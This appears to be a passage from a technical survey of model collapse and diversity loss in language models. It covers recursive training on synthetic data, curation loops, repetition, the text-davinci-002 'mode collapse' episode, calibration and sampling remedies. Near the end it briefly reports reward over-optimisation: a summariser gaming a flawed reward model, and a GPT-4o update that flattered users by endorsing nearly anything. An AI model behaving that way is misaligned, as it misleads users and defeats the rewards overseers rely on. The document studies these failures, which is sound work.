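Here n is the sample size, T is the number of generations, θ̂ is the last model's parameters and θ* is the true ones. A series of models collapses if the last one is practically certain to be at least some fixed distance from the truth, and larger samples don't prevent this.

By this definition, the bell curve collapses because its standard deviation always ends up at zero. The regression collapses only when new labels replace old ones, because when labels accumulate, larger batches can make the lasting error as small as one likes. These results are sensible and don't depend on a few extreme runs. But the definition describes the limit of infinitely many generations, so it doesn't help a developer predict the next five.

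It also adds a ninth definition. Several months later, *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reported that the field still had no general definition.

### The forecast and its weak points

Schaeffer and colleagues endorse no single definition and recommend that researchers report a "model collapse profile", which states separately what happens to average error, the tails, invented data and so on. Different people need different parts of it. A search company may worry most about invented facts, while the loss of tails may do the most harm to minority groups.

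Their own forecast has three parts:

- Population risk will not rise catastrophically or without limit if synthetic data accumulate alongside real data.
- Models will lose some real tails and modes, but nobody knows how many or how fast.
- Scaling laws may change, in ways that researchers have yet to work out under realistic conditions.

This is more guarded than Schaeffer's *Comments on Shumailov et al*, written soon after the *Nature* version appeared. Schaeffer objected that the experiments threw away all or most of the old data at each generation, and concluded that collapse was not a significant threat under current practice.

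The position paper applies the same scrutiny to reassuring results. Bertrand and colleagues' proof of stability assumes that each model starts from its predecessor's parameters, a practice Schaeffer and colleagues had not seen in any leading model. Zhu and colleagues' proof requires the number of synthetic edits to the data to fall by a fixed proportion each generation, but in their own experiment it fell only slightly.

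The first part of the forecast has the best support, from both proofs and experiments, but these results concern population risk. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they knew of no work connecting the other definitions to whether data accumulate. Le has since begun to study that connection by counting rare words.

Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. This is too reassuring, because the calculation uses the time until only one outcome remains, and rare outcomes disappear much sooner.

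The paper also urges researchers to turn to the "diversity collapse happening now". One of the four studies it cites for this is about alignment making language models' concepts less varied. This is a different failure because it doesn't require recursive training, but the paper doesn't point out the change.

Schaeffer and colleagues list several possible objections to their own argument. Critics might say that their picture of current practice is inaccurate or likely to change, that it leaves out settings other than pretraining, or that they missed or misapplied definitions. Critics might also urge caution, because if people publish poor synthetic text freely and the optimists are wrong, the web could fill with material that holds back later models. Schaeffer and colleagues call these points valid but don't answer them in detail.

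### Do the realistic conditions still hold?

The forecast depends on five trends in how leading companies pretrain their models. Computing power, data quantity and data quality all increase. Synthetic data accumulate alongside real data, and the share of real data falls.

The list still seems to be a broadly accurate description of the web in 2026. Computing power has clearly kept growing, and the supply of text leaves some room for growth. The paper cites an estimate of a quadrillion available tokens, about 67 times what Meta used for Llama 3.

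However, selecting data for quality can speed up the loss of rare content. The trend toward better data therefore supports the forecast about population risk but may worsen the forecast about tails.

The assumption that developers train on everything that has accumulated is also less safe, because they may train on only a sample of it. Schaeffer and colleagues call this "accumulate-subsample" and consider it perhaps more realistic. Error appeared to stabilise in experiments, but when they wrote, no theory explained why. Some developers may leave out natural text altogether. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a "fully synthetic" recipe for language models.

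Such a recipe doesn't have to lead to collapse, because the models that generate the data may have been trained on human text. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that train on one another's output. In its theory, a model can train on synthetic data alone without collapsing if all its sources are stable. It collapses if any of its data come, directly or through other models, from a model that has no stable source. If this theory is a good guide, the origin of synthetic data matters more than their share of the training data, and the five trends don't cover origin.

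They also leave out the mixing of different companies' output. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) studies models that unintentionally learn from one another through shared data, whereas most earlier work studied a single line of models.

The biggest gap is probably post-training, which Schaeffer and colleagues set aside. Developers often choose synthetic data for that stage, as Olmo 3's developers did for the Think models, and real data need not accumulate alongside it.

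## How one failure can lead to another

Developers often get synthetic data from chatbots that have already lost variety in post-training. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that preference training makes a model's outputs more alike, and that training other models on those outputs may lead to model collapse. If one failure can cause the other, there is some reason to give them a common name.

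The four failures could share a name because they mostly concentrate probability on too few outputs, though recursively trained models also invent text. Self-reinforcement is a weaker reason, since it clearly fits only two of the four. A repeated sentence makes its next repetition more likely, and reinforcement learning boosts a common answer more than an equally good rare one. In plain recursive training, an outcome's expected share stays the same however common it has become. In a GAN, concentration even counteracts itself, because a discriminator given too many generated 3s learns to reject them.

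The causal links are therefore the most promising part of the case.

### From a narrow generator to a narrow student

A model trained on a narrow generator's output can inherit its gaps in a single round. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) calculate the effect on a learner that memorises answers. It gets a question right if that question appeared in its training data, and wrong otherwise. The probability of the i-th most common question is proportional to 1/i^β, for some β above 1, so some questions are much more common than others.

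With T real examples, the learner's error shrinks roughly as T^(−(1−1/β)), so more data always help. If a generator that covers only the k most common questions supplies the examples, then, leaving out constant factors,

error ≈ T^(−(1−1/β)) + k^(−(β−1)).

The second term doesn't depend on T. For instance, with β = 1.5 and k = 1,000, the missing questions make up 2.4% of real ones. A million real examples would bring the error down to about 0.9%, but no amount of generated data can bring it below 2.4%. Every generated answer is correct, so checking the answers one by one wouldn't reveal the problem.

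The cut-off at k may come from a decoding rule such as nucleus sampling, or from a generator trained on too few examples. Both have the same effect in the formula, which supports using a common name. They still differ in practice, because training the generator on more data fills the gaps left by a small sample but not those left by a decoding rule.

Dohmatob and colleagues also tested a language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They had it continue Wikipedia passages, using nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 and a temperature of 0.9, and trained new models on the continuations. The first generated dataset was still useful, but the second was much less so. Including 2% original text in the training data helped a lot. The theory also predicts this improvement, although in the example above the learner would need on the order of a million examples before its error started to fall again. The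 test combined truncated sampling, limited data and retraining, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) seems to show the opposite, since in its setting one synthetic example per thousand can be enough to stop larger datasets from helping. The results probably differ because the paper's synthetic labels are slightly wrong, whereas the memorising learner's data only leave out questions, which a few real examples can supply.

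*BARE* (2025) compared training data written by the base and instruction-tuned versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama. A small Llama model solved 22.5% of GSM8K's problems after training on math word problems from the base version, and 17.8% after training on problems from the instruction-tuned version. The base version's problems were more varied. Repeated training on generated data can't explain the gap, since there was only one round, but the two versions probably differed in more than the variety of their problems.

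In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on answers to about 15,000 questions. The answers came from people, from Llama alone, or from four different models. They then measured how predictable the fine-tuned models' outputs were to the original Llama. The table shows the average perplexity for the 8-billion-parameter model, with answers from generators of similar size.

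| Source of the training answers | Perplexity of the outputs |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.30 |
| Llama only | 1.26 |
| Four models | 1.38 |
| People | 2.68 |

Using four models also improved predictions of human text compared with using Llama alone. Schaffelder and Gatt conclude that a mix of sources can mitigate the narrowing, but the effect is small compared with that of human data. The single source was always a Llama, so the mixed data were both more varied and less familiar to the model. Training on answers from one unrelated model, such as Qwen, would help separate the effects of variety and familiarity.

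Researchers could compare base and post-trained generators over several rounds of retraining, with the same prompts, sampling rule and amount of data, to separate the loss of diversity inherited from the generator from the loss that recursion adds. A gap in the first round comes from the generator, and if it widens in later rounds, retraining is adding to it.

### When selection turns recursion into preference training

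The image generator Midjourney offers four images for each request, and users pick the one they want to enlarge. A public dataset called JourneyDB collects such picks. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens if each new model trains on its predecessor's most popular outputs. This selection reduces variety, much as RLHF can.

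Each round of their process has three steps:

1. The current model, pₜ, generates K candidates.
2. A person picks one of them. The chance of picking candidate x is proportional to exp(r(x)), where r is the reward.
3. The next model learns the distribution of the picks.

If K is very large, the new model is

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) exp(r(x)) / E[exp(r)],

where E is the average over the current model's outputs. After t rounds, the probability of x is therefore proportional to p₀(x) exp(t·r(x)). This is exactly the RLHF optimum with β = 1/t and the first model as the reference model. The earlier pair of poems, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, would reach odds of 2.7 to 1 after ten rounds and 22,000 to 1 after a hundred, even though nobody had run any reinforcement learning. With four candidates instead of very many, the odds grow about three-quarters as fast when the rewards are this close.

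The main theorem also covers small K. It assumes that each model copies the distribution of picks exactly, that the reward stays fixed and has a maximum, and that the first model gives the top-scoring outputs some probability. The models then converge to the first model restricted to those top-scoring outputs, with their probabilities scaled up to add to one. The limit can therefore contain many outputs, which keep their original odds relative to one another.

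Exact copying rules out sampling error, which is the main cause of loss in the theory of plain recursive training. The table also assumes exact copying, and uses the earlier example of pets to show what other steps do when successive models repeat them. In the selection rows, tortoise has a reward of 1, every other pet has a reward of 0, and there are very many candidates.

| Step repeated in each generation | Dog after 1 | Tortoise after 1 | Dog after 10 | Tortoise after 10 |
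|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.9 | 44% | 0% | 44% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 42% | 1.5% | 63% | 0.01% |
| Selection for tortoises | 39% | 5% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Selection for tortoises, half real data | 39% | 4% | 32% | 22% |

Nucleus sampling does all its damage in the first generation here, while a slightly low temperature does more with each generation. Selection can make the rarest outcome become the most common, which low-temperature sampling never does.

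Mixing in real data limits the narrowing. If half of each training set is real, every outcome keeps at least half its original probability. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the expected value of exp(r) still stays above its starting level. They also bound the KL divergence from the real data, as long as curated outputs make up less than 1/K of the training set, which is a quarter with Midjourney's four candidates.

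They tested the process on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, the model moved towards producing only airplanes within ten rounds. Rewarding images that the classifier recognised confidently, whatever their class, also made the classes increasingly unequal. When two-thirds of the data was real, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average reward still rose before levelling off. Real data may protect less well against sabotage. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data didn't stop people who deliberately picked the wrong images from steering the model.

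People's preferences also differ. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where one reward decides a share of the picks and another decides the rest. It proves that outputs near the top of each reward can both survive if the two rewards disagree enough. If each reward decides half the picks, and its favourites score at least 3 points lower under the other reward, each group ends up with 47–53% of the output. With a gap of 1 point, the guaranteed range widens to 21–79%, and below about 0.7 points the theorem guarantees nothing. Everything outside the two groups still disappears, so the original variety is not preserved.

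*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) extends the theory to several models that train on each other's outputs. In that setting, stronger selection doesn't necessarily bring a model closer to its own users' preferences.

Self-improving language models often use a similar loop. In *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025), a model trains repeatedly on its own solutions after a filter removes the wrong ones. Its first attempts became more accurate, its chance of solving a problem within 20 or 50 attempts stayed about the same, and its outputs became less varied. The paper suggests this is "a form of *mode collapse*", citing a survey of GANs for the term and Gerstgrasser and colleagues' work on recursive training for the mechanism. Neither source covers what the filter does. Some of the lost variety must be wrong answers, which the filter is meant to remove. If the correct solutions also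 became more alike, the filter alone can't explain it, because a model that copied the filtered data exactly would keep the odds of each correct solution the same relative to the others.

Average scores can hide uneven effects of training on synthetic data. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) estimated a Llama 3 model's mathematical skills separately, before and after it trained on accumulated synthetic data. Some weak skills, such as algebra and scheduling, got weaker, and the paper suggests that the same data can reinforce strong skills.

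Some models also judge their own outputs. Ferbach and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case because the reward changes with the model. Suppose the reward for each output is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. With very many candidates, one round squares all the probabilities and rescales them, which is the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.5. Repeating this leaves only the most common output. Unreliable self-evaluation causes the collapse in this example, although *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* treats the two as independent obstacles to self-improvement.

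A control group could separate the effects of selection from those of chance. Some lines of models would train on preferred outputs, and others on the same number of outputs picked at random. If chance is responsible, different lines should lose different things, but if selection is responsible, they should all move towards the same outputs.

### Whether generated loops teach looping

A model trained on another model's output may learn to loop more if that output contains loops. In Pipis and colleagues' small experiment, one looping example in 1,000 was enough to make a model increasingly likely to continue a loop. Repetition might build up fast, because Li and colleagues found over ten times as much of it in GPT-2's greedy output as in the training text. They didn't train another model on that output, so we don't know how much of the increase would carry over.

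Synthetic text from a post-trained model can reduce loops, though, even if it also passes on that model's narrow range of answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote the answers in Alpaca, the dataset that sharply reduced repetition in Llama 2. With Alpaca alone, 15% of the word pairs in the model's output were duplicates, compared with 42% when Li and colleagues mixed in their more repetitive instructions based on Wikipedia.

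A model can also learn to loop from training text that contains no loops. In *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, Guan and Huang (2023) trained GPT-2 from scratch on three versions of Wikipedia text and measured how often it looped under greedy decoding.

| Training text | Outputs that looped |
|---|---|
| Original passages | 60% |
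| Sentences in random order from different passages | 96% |
| Random sentences, with almost no words shared between neighbours | 2% |

The random sentences contained no deliberate loops, but they repeated common words more often than the original passages. Guan and Huang also suggest that unrelated sentences give a model no practice in developing a text over long stretches. But a model trained on the version with almost no shared words hardly looped, even though its sentences were just as disconnected, so ordinary word repetition seems to matter more. That version is very unlike normal English, though, since even words such as "the" could rarely recur.

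They also found that GPT-2 learned to repeat before it learned much else. Early in training, it predicted a word already in the text at about 90% of positions. A student model that has learned too little may therefore loop even if its teacher doesn't, which fits Pipis and colleagues' results with distilled models.

The repetition penalty that Shumailov and colleagues tried doesn't isolate the effect of loops, because it also made the generated text worse in other ways. A cleaner test would be to generate one dataset, then make a second version by replacing the looping passages with other passages from the same model. One new model could train on each version, and both could generate text with the same decoding rule. If the model trained on the second version looped less but lost just as many rare words, then the loops in the original data caused more looping but not the loss of rare words.

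### A shared description

These links are a better reason to give the two failures a shared description, such as "loss of variety", than to give them a single name. A chatbot with narrow output can damage a model trained on its output in one round, and a series of models, each trained on the previous one's output, can lose rare words even when no chatbot or reward is involved. If both failures had the same name, a developer would still have to find out which one had happened.

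A shared mechanism would be a better reason than shared symptoms to give several failures one name. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) describes a possible one. It attributes entropy collapse in reinforcement learning to variance that accumulates over long training and gradually degrades the distribution the model is being trained to match. This resembles the way errors build up across generations in model collapse, so if this explanation holds up, entropy collapse and model collapse may share more than symptoms. But the paper adds this explanation to several others, including the way common algorithms limit increases in a token's probability.

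*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) describes both the damage from self-generated data and some difficulties in reinforcement learning as forgetting. It calls its own account of self-generated data "tautological", because any change in a model's predictions during such training counts as forgetting by definition. A description that broad can be true without helping anyone find the cause of a particular failure.

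The same label can cover different failures within one reinforcement-learning run. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, distinguishes entropy collapse from a failure in which a model earns reward by repeating itself. In the second failure, the reward holds steady or rises while the text turns to nonsense, and the guide recommends a different fix.

Mode collapse in GANs fits this pattern least well. A GAN that never generates 4s can pass that gap on to any model trained on its images. But if a GAN's own training images contain no 4s, it has no missing modes when it generates none, because its output matches its data.

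## A diversity loss blamed on the wrong training method

The term "mode collapse" became popular for chatbots along with a wrong diagnosis of its cause. janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, first published the post on text-davinci-002 as "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". On 19 November 2022, janus announced that OpenAI had apparently not trained this model with RLHF. The post is now called *Mysteries of mode collapse*.

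### What janus observed

In its stock reply about whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 gave a single token a very high probability at most positions, often above 99%. It answered "Are AIs real?" with nearly the same template. At first, janus suspected that the model had overfitted to training examples that answer controversial questions without taking sides.

A short story about an attorney hired by LaMDA, a Google chatbot, changed janus's mind. It was told in the clipped style of the forum 4chan. In version after version the narrator soon walked out, and restarting from a slightly later point led to much the same ending. OpenAI's training examples were unlikely to include such stories, so janus concluded that the narrowing had spread well beyond the kinds of text used in training.

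The random number that text-davinci-002 favoured depended on the prompt. It was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of roughly 10% to 70%. People are also biased when they pick "random" numbers, so a model that imitates them shouldn't be perfectly even. But the model favoured the highest number even when the prompt described a fair die. It spread its answers fairly evenly only when janus disguised the request as a session with a Python interpreter, and then it did better than davinci.

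janus also altered the reply about bugs partway through and let the model continue at temperature 0. One edit had some people believing in bugs "because they naively believe mere shadows to be substance". The reply still ended with exactly the same sentence as before, which left the matter to the individual. janus called such endings attractors and reported finding none like them in the base model, even at low temperatures. The pull had limits, since after one of the edits the model concluded that bugs are probably real.

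### The temperature test

Some people asked janus whether text-davinci-002 was just acting like a base model at a lower temperature. If so, raising the temperature should have restored the variety. At a temperature of 1.4, the replies about bugs hardly changed. At 1.9, they soon broke down into random words, but until then they mostly followed the template.

Suppose, for example, that the template's next token has a probability of 99%, ten sensible alternatives share nearly all of the remaining 1%, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens share the other 0.001%.

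| Temperature | Template token | Sensible alternatives | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1.4 | 93% | 7% | 0.6% |
| 1.9 | 60% | 16% | 24% |

Each nonsensical token gains only a little probability, but there are so many of them that together they become more likely than the sensible alternatives. At a temperature of 1.9, almost every reply would contain nonsense within its first ten tokens.

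The test does rule out the simplest version of the idea. If text-davinci-002 were its base model at a temperature of 0.5, sampling it at 1.9 would be the same as sampling the base model at 0.95, which should give neither gibberish nor a template. Gibberish should appear only when the combined temperature is above 1, and at those temperatures the template should be no more common than in the base model's ordinary output.

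This argument assumes that the base model has no strong preference for the template. janus showed this for davinci, but thought OpenAI had more likely built text-davinci-002 from code-davinci-002. The random numbers are further evidence against a simple change of temperature, because text-davinci-002 ranked them quite differently from both possible base models, and changing the temperature can't alter how outcomes rank.

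### Why RLHF seemed the obvious cause

OpenAI's own announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), encouraged the mistake. It introduced the InstructGPT models as the new default for customers and called RLHF "our core technique". A footnote added that customers were actually getting updated versions, trained with a "similar but slightly different" method. In *OpenAI lied about SFT vs. RLHF*, a forum discussion from February 2025, one participant calls this lying. Another replies that OpenAI didn't explicitly lie, but that the misreading was easy to make and OpenAI did little to correct it.

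In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus reports being unable to remember exactly how the assumption began. For months, janus had told dozens of people about odd behaviour "due to RLHF", and nobody had objected. Some of them seemed likely to know how OpenAI had trained the model, so janus may have mistaken their silence for confirmation.

RLHF also seemed to explain the loss of diversity well. Pretraining rewards a model for being no more certain than its data warrant, so near-certainty about one reply seemed to require a different kind of training, and reinforcement learning was known to reduce entropy. The attractors also made janus suspect that the training had scored whole outcomes rather than single tokens.

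The step about certainty is weak because SFT alone can make a model assign a template a probability near 1 if all the example answers to contested questions follow it. janus first guessed that the model had overfitted to such examples, and that discarded guess was closer to the truth than the title.

janus doesn't blame the borrowed name "mode collapse". But people also use the name in reinforcement learning, for a system that settles on too few actions. A commenter in a later discussion appealed to a "long history of RL having mode-collapse". The name therefore probably made the title sound like a new case of a familiar effect, and gave readers less reason to ask how OpenAI had trained the model.

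### What OpenAI had done

OpenAI's index for researchers describes how the company trained its models, and a commenter summarised the index under janus's correction. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with FeedME, which is SFT on answers written by people and on model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. It did use RLHF for the next model, text-davinci-003, as Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* also explains.

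RLHF may still have contributed indirectly. Another commenter had asked OpenAI's Jan Leike where the top-rated outputs came from, and he answered that they came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. If some of those models had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned their narrowness from their outputs. Keeping only top-rated outputs also favours whatever raters like, much as RLHF does, although it doesn't magnify small differences among the outputs kept.

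A developer who believed the original title might have tried to restore variety by adjusting the KL penalty or adding an entropy bonus. Neither would have helped with text-davinci-002, because its final training had no reinforcement-learning objective to adjust. It would have been better to examine the example answers used in that training.

### The attempt to replicate the results

Another Conjecture post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, followed in March 2023. It included text-davinci-003, an RLHF-trained model that had become available by then. Given janus's original prompt, the model showed no strong preference for 97.

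The author then compared the models' entropy over the numbers on four prompts, two from janus's post and two that imitated a programming session or a command line. The base model wasn't consistently more varied than the others. On another prompt it had the lowest entropy, though text-davinci-002 apparently didn't answer that one with a number. The comparison somewhat favored the fine-tuned models, because janus had already found that text-davinci-002 spread its answers fairly evenly across the numbers when the prompt looked like a Python session.

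In the next test, davinci continued the LaMDA story ten times. Six continuations ended with someone leaving, and three fell into loops of a few repeated sentences. The ending that had seemed strange in text-davinci-002 was therefore also likely for an older model without instruction training.

But the author sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which narrows any model's output and makes loops more likely. With only ten stories, a result of six out of ten is also compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%, so text-davinci-002 could still have been much more likely to end the story this way.

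The post concludes from these results that fine-tuning caused the collapse in text-davinci-002 and that there is no strong argument for expecting RLHF to do more harm. It argues that the KL penalty in RLHF keeps a model's entropy close to that of the reference model, whereas ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty. This is sound if the penalty is strong, but the penalty can be weak. Suppose the reference model picks evenly among the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100. A model that always says 97 has a KL divergence of ln 101, or about 4.6, from it. At β = 0.01 the penalty is only 0.046 points of reward, so even a slightly higher reward for 97 could outweigh it. The reference model is also often the SFT model, and if SFT has already narrowed the answers, the penalty helps to keep them narrow.

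The post also argues that text-davinci-002 is unlikely to have inherited its narrowness from RLHF-trained models, because text-davinci-003 didn't show the same collapse. But OpenAI released text-davinci-003 later, so its behavior is weak evidence about the earlier, unnamed models that supplied the examples.

### Objections to the replication

Commenters pointed out that the first version of the post had used the wrong base model, davinci instead of code-davinci-002. The author added code-davinci-002, and the results changed little, except that davinci had by far the lowest entropy on one prompt and code-davinci-002 never did. The LaMDA stories still came from davinci.

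A second objection was that the measure, next-token entropy, can stay high even if every story ends the same way. Suppose a base model writes equally likely 200-token stories with an average of 3 bits of entropy per token, or 600 bits in total, and one story in 100 ends at a wedding. A model that writes only the wedding stories has lost log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. That is about 0.03 bits per token, too small a drop to notice on a graph.

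This objection doesn't apply to the random numbers, because each answer is a single token and the entropy of that token measures exactly how varied the answers are. The replication is therefore fair evidence that text-davinci-003 didn't share the preference for 97, but it provides little evidence about the variety of stories or poems.

The commenter who raised the objection had found text-davinci-003 far narrower than text-davinci-002 in poetry. When asked for Japanese waka, text-davinci-003, the RLHF model, produced only greeting-card verse, while text-davinci-002 easily varied its topics and even its forms. These were one user's impressions, but they are consistent with the two models having narrowed in different places. The commenter suggested comparing whole texts with embeddings. The post's author had already tried this and given up, because the embeddings placed similar completions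 far apart.

### What calibration can and can't show

Both sides also cited OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which came out just before the replication and showed that GPT-4 was less calibrated after post-training. When a calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, for example, they are right 70% of the time. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.7 percentage points before post-training to 7.4 after.

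This shows that post-training can distort a model's probabilities, but calibration is different from variety. A model that always answers 408 when asked for 17 × 24 is perfectly calibrated and has no variety. A story has no correct ending, so calibration in this sense doesn't apply. The GPT-4 figures also compare only the start and end of post-training, so, like janus's comparison, they can't show that RLHF caused the damage.

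*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares training stages in one line of models based on Mistral-7B. The base model and the SFT-only version were better calibrated than the version that then went through DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. The paper attributes this to the training losses, because those used in pretraining and SFT reward accurate probabilities and DPO's doesn't. So a preference stage can harm calibration even where SFT does little damage.

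The effect isn't universal. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-trained Qwen3 models were better calibrated than their base versions at every size tested. The chat format may also matter. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies tested instruction-tuned models only in that format, which made it hard to separate the effects of the format from those of the training. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. janus had seen something similar with random numbers, where the Python disguise worked much less well inside a chat.

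### When one template wins everywhere

After the correction, janus still believed that RLHF could cause mode collapse, based on two other examples. Both involve over-optimisation, in which training pushes a model so far towards a high predicted reward that people stop liking its outputs.

The first comes from OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked people to compare the results with summaries by the people who wrote the posts. The summaries improved with light optimisation, but with more, people liked them less and less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

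The paper includes eight summaries from a model that had been trained much too far. The posts are about topics such as a broken fridge, a secretive girlfriend and a wish to take up gymnastics, yet all eight summaries contain the misspelt phrase "negatively effecting", some form of the invented word "thoghtwise", and "pls". They still convey the gist of each post.

This model's KL divergence from its starting point was about 250. By the paper's formula, picking the highest-scoring of 2,048 ordinary summaries gives only about 6.6. The pleas for help may reflect a flaw in the reward models. In a separate test on posts whose writers weren't asking for advice, a small reward model from the same project preferred a summary with "What should I do?" added at the end over the original about two-thirds of the time. A larger one did so only a quarter of the time.

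The second example is an anecdote janus heard from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. A team there had accidentally over-optimised a language model for positive sentiment, and it steered every story it was given towards a wedding party. At least once it ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding. Christiano had co-written a paper on training models to continue text with positive sentiment (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), but janus doesn't say whether the wedding model came from that project.

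Unlike text-davinci-002, whose stock replies depended on the question, the summariser and the wedding model each repeated one pattern across very different prompts. This is a loss of across-prompt diversity. We can't tell from the eight summaries how much the summariser varied on any one post, because the paper prints only one summary per post.

Over-optimisation and loss of variety can also occur separately. Even an accurate reward model can narrow a model's answers, as with the two poems scored 1.0 and 0.9. A flawed reward can also spoil answers without anyone measuring a loss of variety. Lambert's *Lecture 9* describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model endorse nearly anything users told it. A reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings had overpowered the main rewards, and OpenAI withdrew the update after three days. To detect over-optimisation, researchers have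 to check whether human ratings fall while the predicted reward rises, because measuring variety can't show this.

### Measurements that would have settled the matter

OpenAI's models differed in both their data and their training methods, and outsiders knew little about either. A commenter on janus's correction therefore suggested training new models with different methods on known data. The models would all need to start from the same base model, with the source of the example answers varied too.

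| Training from the same base model | Result that would be informative |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers written by people | Narrower than the base model: imitating these examples is enough |
| SFT on the base model's top-rated outputs | Narrower than SFT on a random sample of its outputs: selection by raters contributes |
| SFT on an RLHF model's top-rated outputs | Narrower than SFT on the base model's top-rated outputs: the narrowness may be inherited |
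| SFT on people's answers, then RLHF | Narrower than after SFT alone: the RLHF stage adds to the loss |

For random numbers, the researchers would need each model's probability for every number from 0 to 100. OpenAI's interface didn't supply all of these, which left the entropies in the replication uncertain. For stories, they could sample 100 complete texts per prompt from each model at temperature 1 and have readers sort the endings without knowing which model wrote them. If the true rate of an ending were 60%, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. To test for attractors, they could make the same edits to every model's replies and count how often the original ending returns.

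Outsiders soon lost the chance to try this with the original models because OpenAI was already withdrawing code-davinci-002 in March 2023. The later comparison of Olmo 3's checkpoints, whose training data are public, came closer to doing this.

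## Which remedies work for which failure

Raising the temperature stops many repetition loops, but it hardly changed text-davinci-002's stock replies until the output turned into gibberish. A remedy changes how the software picks tokens, what the prompt asks for, what training rewards, or what data the model is trained on. If the part it changes didn't cause the failure, the remedy probably won't help and may do harm.

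### Temperature and truncated sampling

Sampling instead of greedy decoding stopped nearly all of GPT-2's loops, because the way the software picks tokens contributes to the fault.

Variety lost in post-training is harder to recover this way. In janus's temperature test, sensible alternatives and nonsense became more likely together. A sampler that removed only the nonsense might do better, and min-p sampling, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) propose in *Turning Up the Heat*, seems suited to this. It drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. If the fraction is 0.1 and the top answer is dog at 40%, the cut-off is 4%, and only tortoise falls below it.

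In the earlier example at a temperature of 1.9, the template token has 60% of the probability, ten sensible alternatives have 1.6% each, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens share the rest. A min-p fraction of 0.02 puts the cut-off at 1.2%, which removes all the nonsensical tokens and leaves the sensible alternatives with 21% between them. This works only if the software applies the temperature before truncating. If it truncates first, the template token still has 99% and the cut-off is about 2%, so it also removes the sensible alternatives, which have only 0.1% each.

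Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p sampling improved both quality and variety. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-analysed the data in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and disagreed. In the human study, people rated texts from min-p, nucleus sampling and plain sampling at three temperatures. The original analysis left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of the total, and pooled all the settings into a single test. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 separate comparisons in the high-diversity setting. Min-p did significantly better in five of them, but in only one after they corrected for making 12 comparisons.

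That correction is strict, and chance alone would produce fewer than one significant result in 12 on average, so min-p may well have some advantage. But it is far from consistently outperforming the other samplers. In a second human study, which Nguyen's team ran in response to the criticism, min-p beat them only in conditions where it scored worse than it did at lower temperatures. Someone who wants good, varied text would do better to lower the temperature than to switch samplers.

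Schaeffer and colleagues also compared samplers on GSM8K's mathematics problems, at 31 temperatures and with equal amounts of tuning. Min-p performed about as well as the others. In a rerun with a different prompt format, it performed better than the others for two of 12 models. Ding, Li and colleagues report in *Min-k Sampling* that min-p, nucleus and top-k sampling are all extremely sensitive to temperature.

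This dispute is about which sampler is best, and the tests don't show whether any sampler restores a base model's variety. Jiang and colleagues' results are discouraging, since most of their pairs of answers stayed very similar under a sampling method meant to increase variety. Cautious sampling harms models in recursive training, as Alemohammad and colleagues found with image models.

### Repetition penalties

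A repetition penalty makes tokens that are already in the text less likely, which weakens the feedback that sustains a loop. Unlikelihood training builds a penalty into the training objective, and it removed most of the repetition under greedy decoding. A mild penalty during generation is less dependable, because several distilled reasoning models still looped often on LoopBench even with one.

A repetition penalty made Shumailov and colleagues' models worse in recursive training. It is also unlikely to make a chatbot's answers differ between conversations. A model may tell the same joke in 16 conversations without repeating itself within any of them, and the software starts each conversation with no record of the others. The model can avoid repeating an earlier answer only if that answer is in the same text.

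### Typicality bias

A prompt that asks for a list puts several answers in one response. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also asks for the probability of each answer. The user can then pick an answer at random according to those probabilities.

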